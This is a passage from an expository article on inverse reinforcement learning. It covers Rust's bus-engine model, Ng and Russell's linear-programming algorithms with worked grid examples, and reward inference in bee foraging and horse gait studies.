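The table gives estimates for a monthly operating cost that rises linearly with mileage. Costs in the model are in arbitrary units. The last column converts them to dollars using Zurcher's figures for average replacement cost, which were \$9,499 for the newer buses and \$7,513 for the older ones.

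| Buses | Discount factor | Replacement cost (units) | Rise in monthly cost per 5,000 miles (units) | Same rise in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer (67) | 0.9999 | 11.73 | 0.0048 | \$3.91 |
| Newer (67) | 0 | 8.30 | 0.1099 | \$126 |
| Older (37) | 0.9999 | 10.08 | 0.0023 | \$1.71 |
| Older (37) | 0 | 7.64 | 0.0715 | \$70 |

With a discount factor of 0.9999, operating costs rise more than twice as fast on the newer buses as on the older ones. This would explain why, in the raw data, Zurcher replaced engines on the newer buses 57,600 miles sooner on average, even though each replacement cost more.

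The inferred costs depend heavily on the discount factor. A manager who looks ahead will replace an engine to avoid years of slightly higher costs. A manager with a discount factor of 0 considers only the current month, so the engine has to be very expensive to run before replacing it is worthwhile. For a newer bus at 200,000 miles, the inferred extra operating cost is about \$156 a month if Zurcher looked ahead and about \$5,000 if he didn't.

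The lower figure makes more sense intuitively, but the decisions alone are only modest evidence for it. Rust tested the two discount factors against each other. The *p*-value, which measures how surprising the data would be if Zurcher cared only about the current month, was 0.029 for the newer buses and 0.053 for the older ones. Pooling all the buses gives a much smaller *p*-value, about 0.00035. (Rust's table prints 0.0035, which doesn't match the test statistic beside it.) But Rust's tests reject the assumption that the two groups share the same parameters, so the pooled result deserves less weight. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, found some discrepancies in how the data was processed, but got essentially the same *p*-values after resolving them.

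Rust could infer even less about the shape of the cost curve from the data. He tried several shapes, including one that flattens as mileage rises and one that becomes steeper, and his tests couldn't reject any of them. He preferred the straight line and the square root partly because they were simple and fitted what he already knew about buses. He also couldn't infer the overall level of operating costs, because adding \$100 a month to the cost of both choices wouldn't change any decision. He set the operating cost of a new engine to zero.

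The model also left out some of Zurcher's options. The company moved older buses to charter work and quieter routes, which is another way to avoid breakdowns. Rust treated the distance each bus traveled as something Zurcher didn't choose, and acknowledged that this wasn't strictly correct.

### The same formulas with different aims

Machine-learning researchers later derived Rust's choice formula in a different way. In their survey, Rawat and Rust compare the machine-learning literature with the economic one, which they call *dynamic discrete choice*. Rust helped found the economic literature, so he isn't a neutral judge of how much the fields share, but the mathematics is easy to check.

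In the general form, $Q(s, a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the probability of choosing it is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\sigma}}$$

Economists call this the *multinomial logit* formula and machine-learning researchers call it *softmax*. The number $\sigma$ controls how random the choices look. Both fields also replace the maximum in Bellman's equation with a smooth version:

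$$V(s) = \sigma \log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}$$

In the two-state world from earlier, staying in B is worth 0.9 more than moving, and the difference is the same under the smooth version of Bellman's equation. An agent in B therefore stays 71% of the time when $\sigma$ is 1 and 99.99% of the time when $\sigma$ is 0.1. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, the agent becomes the perfect optimizer of the original example.

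The two fields explain the other 29% differently. Economists following Rust assume that the agent always takes the best action, and that it moved because of something the observer couldn't see. In much of inverse reinforcement learning, the agent deliberately chooses at random because its objective includes a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable its choices are. Rawat and Rust show that this bonus has the same effect on behavior as the economists' hidden information, but they doubt that people value unpredictability for its own sake.

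Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method also uses the softmax formula, but with values from the ordinary Bellman equation, so it effectively treats departures from the best action as mistakes. An agent that knows it will sometimes make mistakes should plan for them, but the agent in their model doesn't.

When the formulas are identical, choice data alone can't settle which explanation is right. The answer matters to someone building a machine that acts on the inferred reward. If the agent moved by mistake, the machine should stay in B, but if the agent moved because it had noticed something, a machine that always stays will sometimes be wrong.

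The fields also use the inferred reward for different purposes. Rawat and Rust say the economic work mainly aims to predict the effects of policies, while inverse reinforcement learning mainly aims to train machines to do complex tasks. If a robot only has to perform a task in the setting where it saw the demonstrations, it can use any reward that produces the right behavior. But an economist studying a new tax needs a reward that still predicts behavior after the tax changes people's options.

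Economists have therefore paid close attention to what the data can determine, which they call the *identification problem*. If rewards depend on both state and action, the two-state world has four unknown rewards, but the agent's behavior provides only two numbers, the probability of staying in A and the probability of staying in B. A common solution is to fix the reward of one action in each state in advance. For example, in a recent study of people reading serialized fiction, the researchers assumed that a reader who quits gets a reward of zero.

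If the assumption is wrong, the model can still fit the observed choices perfectly but make wrong predictions about a new environment. Rawat and Rust point out that this problem extends beyond economics. If the method confused what drivers want with how city traffic moves, a self-driving car that learned its reward in a city might drive badly on country roads, where traffic behaves differently.

### What was new in Russell's version

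Russell knew about some of the economic work. The 1998 reference list, as the publisher gives it, includes Sargent's study of labor demand and a 1994 manuscript by Rust on whether people follow Bellman's principle. It doesn't include the bus-engine study or any work on inverse optimal control, including Kalman's. These omissions don't prove that Russell was unaware of the work, particularly in a three-page abstract.

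Control theorists and economists had therefore already worked backward from behavior to an objective, but Russell's version was much more general. Kalman's result covered linear systems with quadratic costs, and Rust chose a formula for operating costs and estimated its coefficients. The 1998 definition doesn't assume any particular kind of environment or reward. This made the question relevant to foraging bees and galloping horses as well as pilots and bus managers, but it also removed the restrictions that had made the earlier problems solvable.

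Russell also asked for a record of what the agent senses. Obermayer and Muckler knew what was on their operators' displays, but their method couldn't represent an operator who used the display to estimate something it didn't show. Rust knew that Zurcher had information that wasn't in the records, and had to treat it as random noise.

Russell's other change was to propose that a learning agent could do the inferring, and might then use the inferred reward to decide how to act. In the earlier studies, a researcher did the inferring to understand an operator or predict the effect of a policy.

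Inverse reinforcement learning and inverse optimal control then developed largely side by side. According to Rawat and Rust, they merged in 2016 with Guided Cost Learning, a method that represents the cost function with neural networks and applies to continuous control tasks like those in robotics.

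## How the first algorithms computed a reward from behavior

Kalman had looked for every performance index that makes a given control law optimal. Ng and Russell began in much the same way in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, presented at a conference at Stanford in the summer of 2000. They worked out every reward function that makes a given policy optimal in an MDP, and then needed a way to choose one.

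Two of the three algorithms use the agent's complete policy, one in a world with few enough states to list and the other in a world with too many. The third needs only a sample of the agent's trajectories.

### When a policy is optimal

Suppose the observer knows the agent's whole policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor, and only the rewards are missing. In a world with $N$ states:

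- $R$ is a column of $N$ numbers, the unknown reward in each state.
- $V$ is a column of $N$ numbers, the value of each state under the observed policy $\pi$.
- $P_\pi$ is a table with one row per state, which gives the probability of each next state if the agent follows $\pi$.
- $P_a$ is the same kind of table for an agent that takes action $a$ in every state.
- $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves any column it multiplies unchanged.

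The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so $V = R + \gamma P_\pi V$. Solving for $V$ gives

$$V = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$$

The inverse always exists because $\gamma$ is less than 1. Each row gives the agent's expected number of visits to every state from one starting state, with later visits discounted. Multiplying these counts by the rewards gives the values.

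The policy is optimal if no other action would lead, on average, to a better next state. The current state's reward cancels out of this comparison, as it did in the forward problem, which leaves $P_\pi V \ge P_a V$ for every action $a$. Substituting the formula for $V$ gives Ng and Russell's condition:

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

The inequality must hold in every row, meaning in every state. If it does, $V$ satisfies Bellman's equation. That equation has only one solution, so the policy must be optimal. If the inequality fails in some state, the agent could do better by switching to action $a$ there.

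Everything in the condition except $R$ is known, so each row is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards. The observer doesn't have to solve the forward problem for each candidate reward, because the data already include the policy.

### The two states, solved backward

In the two-state world, the observer sees the agent move from A to B and stay in B. With a discount factor of 0.9,

$$P_\pi = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (I - 0.9\,P_\pi)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 9 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

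An agent that starts in A spends one step there and then, after discounting, the equivalent of nine steps in B. The values are therefore $V(A) = R(A) + 9R(B)$ and $V(B) = 10R(B)$.

In A, the agent chose to go to B when it could have stayed, so $V(B) \ge V(A)$. In B, it chose to stay when it could have gone to A, which gives the same inequality. Subtracting one value from the other leaves

$$R(B) \ge R(A)$$

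This is all the behavior reveals. The true rewards, 0 in A and 1 in B, pass the test, but so do −3 and −2. On a graph with $R(A)$ on one axis and $R(B)$ on the other, the observation rules out exactly half the plane.

A reward of zero in both states also satisfies the condition, because it makes every policy optimal, including the observed one. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* that every constant reward does too. An agent that gets 7 in every state has no reason to prefer one action over another. Ng and Russell called this problem *degeneracy*. Zero and constant rewards satisfy the condition in every MDP of this kind, not just in small examples.

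Requiring the observed policy to be the *only* optimal one would turn the inequality into $R(B) > R(A)$ and exclude constant rewards. But as Skanda Vaidyanath explains in a review of the paper, rewards arbitrarily close to zero would still qualify. For example, the agent might get 0 in A and a millionth of a point in B.

### Choosing one reward

Ng and Russell's remedy was to prefer rewards under which the agent's choices are clearly right. In each state, they took the gap between the action the agent chose and the next-best action, then looked for the reward function with the largest total gap. They also subtracted a penalty for large rewards, on the grounds that smaller rewards make a simpler explanation:

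$$\text{maximize} \quad \sum_{s} \min_{a \ne \pi(s)} \left[(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R\right]_s - \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|$$

The reward must also satisfy the optimality condition and stay between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ in every state. Doubling all the rewards doubles the objective, so without this bound a positive objective could grow without limit. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

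With a few extra variables to handle the minimum and the absolute values, this is a *linear program*, a search for the numbers that maximize a weighted sum subject to inequalities between weighted sums. Computers solve such problems efficiently, even with many thousands of variables.

In the two-state world, the gap is $R(B) - R(A)$ in both states. If rewards have to lie between −1 and 1, the objective is

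$$2\,(R(B) - R(A)) - \lambda\,(|R(A)| + |R(B)|)$$

Raising $R(B)$ from 0 to 1 adds 2 to the total gap and $\lambda$ to the penalty, as does lowering $R(A)$ from 0 to −1. If $\lambda$ is below 2, each change adds more to the gap than to the penalty, so the solution is $R(A) = -1$ and $R(B) = 1$. If $\lambda$ is above 2, each change adds more to the penalty, so both rewards stay at 0.

The recovered reward ranks the states correctly, but it penalizes being in A, which the true reward doesn't. An observer who knew that rewards couldn't be negative could replace the lower bound with zero, as Zhu and colleagues suggest, and get the true rewards of 0 and 1.

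The threshold of 2 depends on how one writes the objective. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (2023) measures the gap between the full values of the two actions, which include the discount on the next state. Each gap in the two-state world is then 0.9 times as large, so the threshold falls to 1.8.

The penalty does more in a larger world. Take three rooms in a row, with the actions "left" and "right". Going left in room 1 or right in room 3 just bumps the agent into a wall, so it remains where it is. The observed agent always goes right, and the discount factor is again 0.9. The three gaps add up to

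$$3.8\,R(3) - 1.8\,R(2) - 2\,R(1)$$

and the answer changes in stages as $\lambda$ rises:

| $\lambda$ | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.8 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1.8 to 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 to 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When $\lambda$ is between 2 and 3.8, the explanation is that the agent likes room 3, which is the simplest one that isn't empty. Vaidyanath reports that Ng and Russell found the same sudden drop to zero and recommended a value of $\lambda$ just below the point where this happens. Zhu and colleagues give a formula for this threshold but say it is more commonly found by repeatedly narrowing an interval.

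But the simplest explanation may be false. Suppose room 2 is really worth 0.5 to the agent and room 3 is worth 1. The agent would still always go right, so the observer would see the same policy and get the same table. No value of $\lambda$ produces the true rewards. Ng and Russell chose the preference for small rewards and wide gaps, which they described as a heuristic, rather than deriving it from the behavior.

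### Rewards built from features

A car's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so nobody can list a reward for each. Ng and Russell's second algorithm describes the reward as a weighted sum of *features*, known functions of the state that a designer chooses in advance:

$$R(s) = \alpha_1 \phi_1(s) + \alpha_2 \phi_2(s) + \cdots + \alpha_d \phi_d(s)$$

The observer now has to find only the $d$ weights. Values are discounted sums of rewards, so they are also weighted sums, with the same weights. If $V_i$ is the value the policy would have if feature $i$ were the entire reward, then $V = \alpha_1 V_1 + \cdots + \alpha_d V_d$. The optimality condition is therefore linear in the weights, and a linear program can still find them.

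With infinitely many states there are infinitely many inequalities, so Ng and Russell checked them only at a large random sample of states.

The features may also be too limited to explain the behavior. In the three rooms, suppose the only feature is whether the agent is in room 2, and let $w$ be its weight. The agent's choice in room 1 requires $0.1w \ge 0$, but its choice in room 2 requires $-0.9w \ge 0$, so only $w = 0$ satisfies both. A method that enforces every constraint would return a reward of zero everywhere, which is useless.

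Ng and Russell therefore penalized violations instead of forbidding them. According to Vaidyanath, the score is a sum that includes positive gaps as they are and doubles negative ones. The algorithm also limits the size of the weights. With $w = -1$, the gaps in rooms 1, 2 and 3 are −0.1, 0.9 and 1, which score −0.2, 0.9 and 1, for a total of 1.7, the highest available. The algorithm would infer that the agent dislikes room 2, which explains its choices in rooms 2 and 3 but gets its choice in room 1 slightly wrong.

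The output would not show that the real attraction was room 3, because the designer left that room out of the features.

### Working from trajectories

Ng and Russell's trajectory algorithm doesn't need the whole policy, or an explicit table of transition probabilities. It compares the observed agent with a growing list of rivals. Vaidyanath and The Gradient's *Learning from humans* give the steps:

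1. For each feature, add up its discounted total along each observed trajectory and average the results. Any choice of weights then gives an estimate of what the agent's behavior is worth from the starting state.
2. Make up a random policy, simulate it, and estimate its feature totals in the same way.
3. Use a linear program to find the weights that make the observed agent do better than the rivals by as much as possible. Shortfalls count double, as before.
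4. Solve the forward problem for the resulting reward, and add the optimal policy to the list of rivals.
5. Return to step 3, and stop when the result is satisfactory.

In the three rooms, let the features record which room the agent is in, and let the weights range from −1 to 1. Everyone starts in room 1, and the first rival happens to be a policy of always going left. The feature totals are discounted numbers of steps in each room:

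| Policy | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agent | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| Always left | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, but back again from room 3 | 1 | 4.74 | 4.26 |

Compared with the rival that always goes left, the observed agent spends less time in room 1 and more in rooms 2 and 3. The linear program therefore gives room 1 a weight of −1 and the other two rooms a weight of 1 each. The weight for room 2 is a poor guess, since the agent only passed through that room on its way to room 3.

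The mistake shows up in the next step. If rooms 2 and 3 are equally good, an optimal agent can go back and forth between them, as in the last row of the table, but the observed agent didn't do this. With both rivals on the list, the best weights are −1, −1 and 1. The optimal policy for these weights is to go right every time, as the observed agent did.

The loop saves a great deal of work because it adds only rival policies that do well under the current guess. The number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of states, according to a lecture from the Indian Institute of Science. A 5 × 5 grid with four actions has $4^{25}$ policies, or about $10^{15}$.

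Ng and Russell's algorithm is still slow because each round requires solving the forward problem again, and they gave no definite rule for when to stop. Brown University (2024) calls the algorithm "not very practical/efficient but still important first step" in its course slides. Abbeel and Ng kept the loop in their 2004 method but aimed to match the expert's feature totals.

### The experiments

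Ng and Russell tested the algorithms on three simulated problems, whose designs Shaz-5, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, restates alongside a reimplementation.

The first experiment used a 5 × 5 grid. The agent started in the lower-left square and headed for the upper-right one, where the run ended. It could move in the four compass directions, but 30% of the time it moved in a random direction instead. Only one square carried a reward. The algorithm received the optimal policy and the transition probabilities and had to recover the rewards. According to The Gradient, the estimated reward became simpler as Ng and Russell raised $\lambda$, as it does in the three-room example. The Indian lecture compares results at $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 1.05$ on a grid with the same goal and noise.

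The feature-based algorithm was tested on the *mountain car*, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The state is the car's position and velocity, both continuous. The true reward was −1 for every step until the car reached the top, with no discounting. The algorithm could build its reward only from the car's position, using 26 bell-shaped features spread along the track.

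Even a constant reward affects which behavior is best in this problem, because the run ends when the car reaches the top. If the reward is −1 per step, the car should finish quickly, but if it is +1, the car should never finish. An observer who sees the car trying to reach the top can therefore infer that the reward is negative.

For the trajectory algorithm, Ng and Russell used a continuous version of the grid, a square with sides of length 1. Each action moved the agent 0.2 in the intended direction, plus some noise. The reward was 1 inside a square with sides of 0.2 in the top-right corner and 0 everywhere else. The agent could stay in that corner and keep collecting the reward. The features were two-dimensional bell-shaped curves.

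Shaz-5 reports a reward that closely matches the true one on the first grid, one that "captures the structure" of the true reward on the hill, and "reasonable solutions" on the continuous grid. These are the reimplementer's own results and include no measure of error.

Zhu and colleagues ran the algorithm for complete policies on a larger, 16 × 16 grid with five actions, a 10% chance of a random move and $\lambda = 2$. The *cosine similarity* between the true and recovered rewards, which is 1 for a perfect match up to scale and around 0 for a random guess, was 0.85. The optimal policy for the recovered reward matched the original in 94% of states, and the calculation took 1.65 seconds.

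The two policies differ in the other 6% of squares, about 15. The linear program only allows rewards that make the observed policy optimal, so apart from rounding, the policies can differ only where the recovered reward makes two actions equally good. A robot trained on that reward might therefore act differently from the demonstrator in those squares.

These tests favored the algorithm because the observed agents were optimal by construction. On both grids, Ng and Russell also chose the kind of reward their heuristic selects, with a single rewarded area and zeros elsewhere. If they had given some of the other squares small rewards that didn't change the policy, the algorithm would have returned the same answer and missed those rewards.

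### What a field observer would be missing

The optimality condition compares what an animal did with what it could have done. A biologist who watches a heron stand in one pool all morning therefore has to know what would have happened if it had flown to the next pool, which watching it stay put doesn't reveal. The algorithms for complete policies also require what the heron would do in every other state, including states it never enters.

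The trajectory algorithm replaces these requirements with others that are just as demanding. The observer must be able to simulate any policy in the heron's environment and find the optimal policy for any reward. An engineer with a driving simulator may be able to do this, but a biologist can't make the heron follow a random policy and would need an accurate simulation of both the bird and the fish.

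Estimating the transition probabilities from data introduces errors. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that no earlier work guaranteed that a reward inferred from estimated probabilities would make the observed policy optimal under the true probabilities. If the agent's choice is only tied with another action, a tiny error can reverse the inequality that makes the choice optimal, and no finite amount of data removes this risk.

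For cases where some reward makes every observed choice strictly better than the alternatives, they propose a different optimization problem and prove that it works with enough observations. The number needed grows roughly with the square of the number of states. The guarantee is very conservative. For the two-state world, assuming the observations cover both states equally, their formula requires about 27 million observations for 95% confidence, while someone who knew that the buttons were reliable would need only four presses.

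The behavior also has to be optimal for a single reward that never changes. Suppose an agent in the two-state world always presses "move". Its choice in A implies that B is at least as good, and its choice in B implies the reverse, so the two rewards must be equal. Komanduru and Honorio describe a case in which no nonzero reward fits the behavior, though more precisely, no reward that distinguishes between the states fits, since a constant reward always does. With any penalty, the algorithm returns a reward of zero.

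Such an agent may still be acting sensibly. It may be collecting a bonus for each trip from A to B, like the agent in the earlier example, but a reward that depends only on the state can't represent that. It may also be running errands, so its goal changes when it arrives.

Zhu and colleagues warn that animals in behavioral experiments often pursue a series of subgoals like this, and that the original method is then likely to return zero. They split the record where the goal changes and infer a separate reward for each part. They tested this on a simulated snake that chases one reward at a time on a 48 × 48 grid, but they told the algorithm when each reward moved, which a biologist would have to work out from the behavior.

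Ng and Russell knew about many of these gaps. They listed noisy observations, imperfect choices, partial observability and rewards that fit only part of the state space as problems for later work, according to Vaidyanath and Mittal's (2023) summary of the paper.

Researchers still use the inequalities. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents inverse reinforcement learning in this form, but lets the observed agent violate an inequality with a penalty. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) combines several imperfect demonstrators, each of whom narrows the set of possible rewards, and tests the method on a grid world and on fine-tuning a language model.

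Other researchers replaced the heuristic with probabilities. Ramachandran and Amir start with a *prior*, a judgment of how plausible each reward function is before seeing the data, and update it according to how well each function predicts the agent's choices. In the two-state world, a zero reward makes both options equally likely, so ten correct choices in a row have a probability of about 0.1%. Under the true reward, with $\sigma = 1$ in the softmax formula, the probability is about 3.3%, so the evidence favors the true reward by about 34 to 1. The *maximum entropy* method, which Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008, finds the most random behavior that matches the observed agent's average feature totals and uses the reward weights that produce it. Neither method can distinguish rewards of 0 and 1 from rewards of 5 and 6 if the agent never leaves this world, because both pairs predict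 the same choices.

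## Explaining animal and human behavior

A biologist who wants to model a bee as an optimizer has to find out what reward it is optimizing, because nobody chose that reward the way an engineer can choose a robot's. The reward may combine nectar, time and danger in unknown proportions.

### Models that took the reward for granted

In 1995, at the conference where Russell presented his abstract three years later, Sejnowski, Dayan and Montague, in *Predictive Hebbian Learning*, reviewed a theory of how animals learn to predict. At each moment the animal senses various stimuli and also receives a single number, the reward. It learns to predict the discounted sum of future rewards by correcting its prediction whenever something surprises it. The size of the surprise is the *temporal-difference error*:

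$$\epsilon = r + \gamma V(\text{next}) - V(\text{now})$$

Some dopamine neurons behave much like this error. In an untrained animal, many of them fire when a reward arrives. Once the animal has learned that a light predicts the reward, more of them fire at the light and few at the reward.

The theory explains how an animal learns from a reward but not why anything has the reward value it does. This gap hardly matters in a laboratory, where the experimenter keeps a rat hungry, rewards it with food and knows roughly what it is working for. The same gap exists in Doya and Sejnowski's 1995 model of birdsong, which Russell also cites. In the model, a young bird experiments with sounds and gets a higher reward the more its song resembles one it has memorized from an adult. Doya and Sejnowski assume that real birds value this resemblance, and they also assume how birds judge it, whether by pitch,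 rhythm or syllable order.

Decision analysts already had ways to study rewards with several parts. The 1998 reference list includes Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. The simplest way to combine several attributes is to score each one separately and add up the scores:

$$U = w_1 u_1(x_1) + w_2 u_2(x_2) + \cdots + w_n u_n(x_n)$$

Ng and Russell's feature-based reward later took the same form. The formula assumes that attributes don't interact, so it can't represent a bee that minds danger more when carrying a full load.

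An analyst can find a person's weights by asking questions, such as how much longer a commute the person would accept if the rent were \$100 lower, but a biologist has to infer a bee's weights from its behavior.

### What a foraging bee might be maximizing

Russell cites a model of bee foraging that Montague and others published in *Nature* in 1995. Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski had described an earlier version in *Foraging in an Uncertain Environment Using Predictive Hebbian Learning*. They wanted to reproduce experiments in which Leslie Real and colleagues let bumblebees forage on artificial flowers. Every blue flower held 2 microliters of nectar, while a third of the yellow flowers held 6 microliters and the rest were empty. Both colors averaged the same amount of nectar, but the bees made 85% of their visits to blue flowers. When the experimenters swapped the colors, the bees changed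 their preference within one to three visits.

The model bee keeps a prediction of the reward from each color. After visiting a flower, it moves its prediction for that color toward the reward it received, by a fraction $\lambda$ of the difference. It then chooses the next flower using the softmax formula. The model fitted best with $\lambda = 0.9$, which makes each prediction depend almost entirely on the last flower of that color. Model bees made 83% of their visits to blue flowers before the swap and 20% afterward, compared with 85% and 23% for the real bees.

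Montague and colleagues had to supply the reward themselves. They assumed that it rises with the volume of nectar but flattens as the volume grows, a shape that Harder and Real had proposed on biomechanical grounds. A curve like this already favors the constant flowers. If, for illustration, $v$ microliters are worth $v/(v+2)$, a blue flower is worth 0.5. A full yellow flower is worth 0.75, but only one in three is full, so yellow flowers are worth 0.25 on average.

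Physiological evidence supports part of this reward function. Honeybees have a neuron, VUMmx1, that becomes active when they taste sugar, and stimulating it can replace the sugar in training. This is good evidence that sugar is rewarding, but it doesn't show the shape of the reward curve or what else the reward depends on.

The bees' preference for blue may come from how they average their nectar intake rather than from an aversion to risk. Suppose a bee takes 2 seconds to reach and enter a flower and 1 second to drink each microliter. Then $v/(v+2)$ is also the nectar collected per second at that flower. A bee that averages this rate over flowers gets 0.5 from blue and 0.25 from yellow, so it prefers blue. But over a whole afternoon both colors average 2 microliters every 4 seconds, and a bee that maximized its total intake wouldn't care which it visited. Harder and Real proposed this explanation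 in 1987, arguing that bumblebees maximize something like the flower-by-flower average.

Forgetfulness could also produce the same preference. Suppose a bee values nectar strictly in proportion to its volume, so that a blue flower is worth 1 and a full yellow flower 3, but remembers only the last flower of each color. With $\sigma = 0.5$ in the softmax formula, this bee picks yellow 98% of the time after a full yellow flower and 12% of the time after an empty one. Empty yellow flowers are twice as common as full ones, and the bee takes much longer to return to yellow after an empty one. In the long run, it makes about 83% of its visits to blue flowers, the same proportion as the model bees, although its reward includes no dislike of risk.

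The overall proportion of visits can't distinguish a settled preference for blue flowers from forgetfulness, but the order of visits can help. A bee with a settled preference for blue picks yellow about 15% of the time, regardless of how much nectar the last yellow flower held, while a forgetful bee goes straight back to yellow after finding a full one. An inference method that assumes a fixed policy can't represent the forgetful bee and would attribute the bee's behavior to its reward function.

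Experimenters can also look for the point where the animal has no preference. This point is more informative than a preference because it gives the observer an equation rather than an inequality. In another of Real's experiments, the constant flowers held 0.5 microliters, and the average volume in the variable flowers was increased until the bees visited both types equally. With the illustrative curve above and one variable flower in three full, each full flower would have to hold 3 microliters, which makes the average twice the volume in the constant flowers. Montague and colleagues found that their model matched both the trend and the spread of the real bees' indifference points, again with $\lambda = 0.9$.

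None of these experiments varied the distance to the flowers. Biologists have two main candidates for how a bee weighs energy against flying. It may maximize its net energy gain per minute, or its net gain per unit of energy spent. The two can conflict, as in this invented example:

| Patch | Energy gained | Energy spent | Minutes | Net gain per minute | Net gain per unit spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
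| Near | 20 | 2 | 10 | 1.8 | 9 |
| Far | 50 | 8 | 20 | 2.1 | 5.25 |

A bee that maximizes net energy gain per minute flies to the far patch, while a bee that maximizes net gain per unit of energy used stays near the hive. Flying can also harm the bee, so staying near the hive may be less wasteful than it seems. Higginson and Gilbert (2004) note that honeybee workers accumulate wing damage as they age, and that bumblebees with clipped wings die sooner. If every flight shortens a bee's working life, a bee that sensibly limits its flying will appear to work too little under a model that includes only sugar and time.

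The state of the colony might also matter. A forager whose colony will starve on an average day's intake should choose the variable flowers, because only an above-average day will save it. Banschbach and Waddington tested this in *Risk-sensitive foraging in honey bees* (1994) by offering honeybees a choice between a constant 20% sugar solution and one that was sometimes 10% and sometimes 30%. The colony's honey stores had no effect on the bees' choices, and individual bees differed in which solution they preferred. A reward function fitted to their pooled choices might not describe any individual bee.

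Finally, bumblebees may make some visits to gather information. Keasar (2002) points out that, to maximize expected reward, a gambler facing several slot machines should find the best one as soon as possible and then stick to it. Bumblebees instead typically make most, but not all, of their visits to one rich and abundant species of flower. The other visits may be to check whether another species has improved. If so, an observer who took every visit as a sign of preference would overrate the poorer flowers.

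### Why a horse breaks into a gallop

Attributes are hard to measure separately in a bee but easier in a horse. An experimenter can set a horse's speed with a treadmill, measure its energy use from the oxygen it consumes, and measure the force on its legs. Russell cites two studies, both co-written by C. R. Taylor, that reached different conclusions about why horses change gait.

Hoyt and Taylor's 1981 study suggested that energy use explains how horses choose their gaits and speeds. Taylor later explained that horses moving freely over the ground choose the speed within each gait that uses the least energy per unit of distance. That minimum was the same for walking, trotting and galloping. Hoyt and Taylor also found that trotting uses more energy than galloping above a certain speed, and that ponies changed gait at about that speed. However, they hadn't rigorously measured the speed at which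 the ponies changed gait.

Ten years later, Farley and Taylor challenged this explanation in *A mechanical trigger for the trot-gallop transition in horses* (1991). Their horses began to gallop at a speed where galloping still used more energy than trotting. Switching did reduce the peak force on muscles, tendons and bones, and presumably the risk of injury. Horses carrying weights switched at a lower speed but at the same critical level of force.

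Both explanations can be written as a single reward. Let $\Delta E(v)$ be the extra energy that trotting costs over galloping at speed $v$, and $\Delta F(v)$ the extra peak force. A horse that tries to keep both low, with a weight $w$ on force, should change gait where

$$\Delta E(v) + w\,\Delta F(v) = 0$$

If $w$ is zero, the horse should switch from trotting to galloping at the speed where both gaits use the same energy. If the horse also minds force, and trotting produces more of it, the horse should switch at a lower speed, where galloping still uses more energy. How much lower depends on $w$, so the switching speed measures the trade-off between energy and force, as an indifference point measures a bee's trade-off.

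In *The energetics of the trot gallop transition*, Wickler and colleagues compared horses on a slope and on level ground to test whether force or energy triggers the switch from trot to gallop. Peak forces at a given trotting speed should be the same on both, so if force is the trigger, horses should switch at the same speed. If energy is the trigger, they should switch at the speed where trotting and galloping use equal energy, which the researchers expected to be lower on the slope.

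Wickler and colleagues conditioned seven horses on a treadmill for 9 to 12 months, then changed its speed in steps of 0.25 meters per second, holding each step for a minute. Each horse switched back and forth between trotting and galloping over a range of speeds, rather than changing gait at a single speed. The researchers therefore recorded the fastest speed at which each horse trotted for a full minute and the slowest at which it galloped for a full minute.

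To measure the energy costs, they had to get the horses to use the wrong gait. They trained them with voice, visual cues and a light touch on the halter to trot at speeds where they would normally gallop, and the reverse. They measured oxygen use for three minutes in one gait and three in the other without changing the speed of the belt. Two horses went lame before this part, and for a third the two costs never became equal on the slope. The averages, in meters per second, were:

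| Surface | Both gaits cost the same | Fastest steady trot | Slowest steady gallop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 5.11 | 5.09 | 5.71 |
| 10% incline | 4.43 | 4.44 | 4.98 |

The speed at which the horses stopped trotting steadily was 0.65 meters per second lower on the slope than on level ground, and the speed at which the two gaits use the same amount of energy fell by almost exactly as much. The energy explanation predicts this drop, while the force explanation predicts no change.

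The averages agree better than the individual horses do. On the slope, one horse, GT, kept trotting steadily up to 5.14 meters per second, although galloping took less energy from 4.39. Another, Red, stopped trotting steadily at 4.03, although trotting took less energy up to 4.45. The comparison included only four horses, and differences in opposite directions largely cancel out in the average. Hoyt worked on both studies, so this wasn't an independent check of the 1981 result. Wickler and colleagues based their claim that a slope leaves peak forces unchanged on theory and earlier work.

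The experiment also conflicts directly with Farley and Taylor's, in measurement as well as interpretation. Farley and Taylor defined the change of gait as the slowest steady gallop. At that speed, their horses used more energy galloping than they would have used trotting, while the horses of Wickler and colleagues used less.

It is not even clear whether forces rise or fall when a horse starts to gallop. Smith, Olsen and colleagues note in *Do Forces Trigger The Trot-Gallop Transition?* that some studies suggest they rise. If so, a horse trying to limit force should delay galloping rather than start early.

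An observer's list of features may also be incomplete. Granatosky (2019), in *Interstride variability triggers gait transitions in mammals and birds*, compared the change from walking to running in nine species and found that energy savings didn't predict when the animals switched. They seemed instead to change gait to keep their strides regular. An observer who listed only energy and force as features would have had to attribute the change to one or the other.

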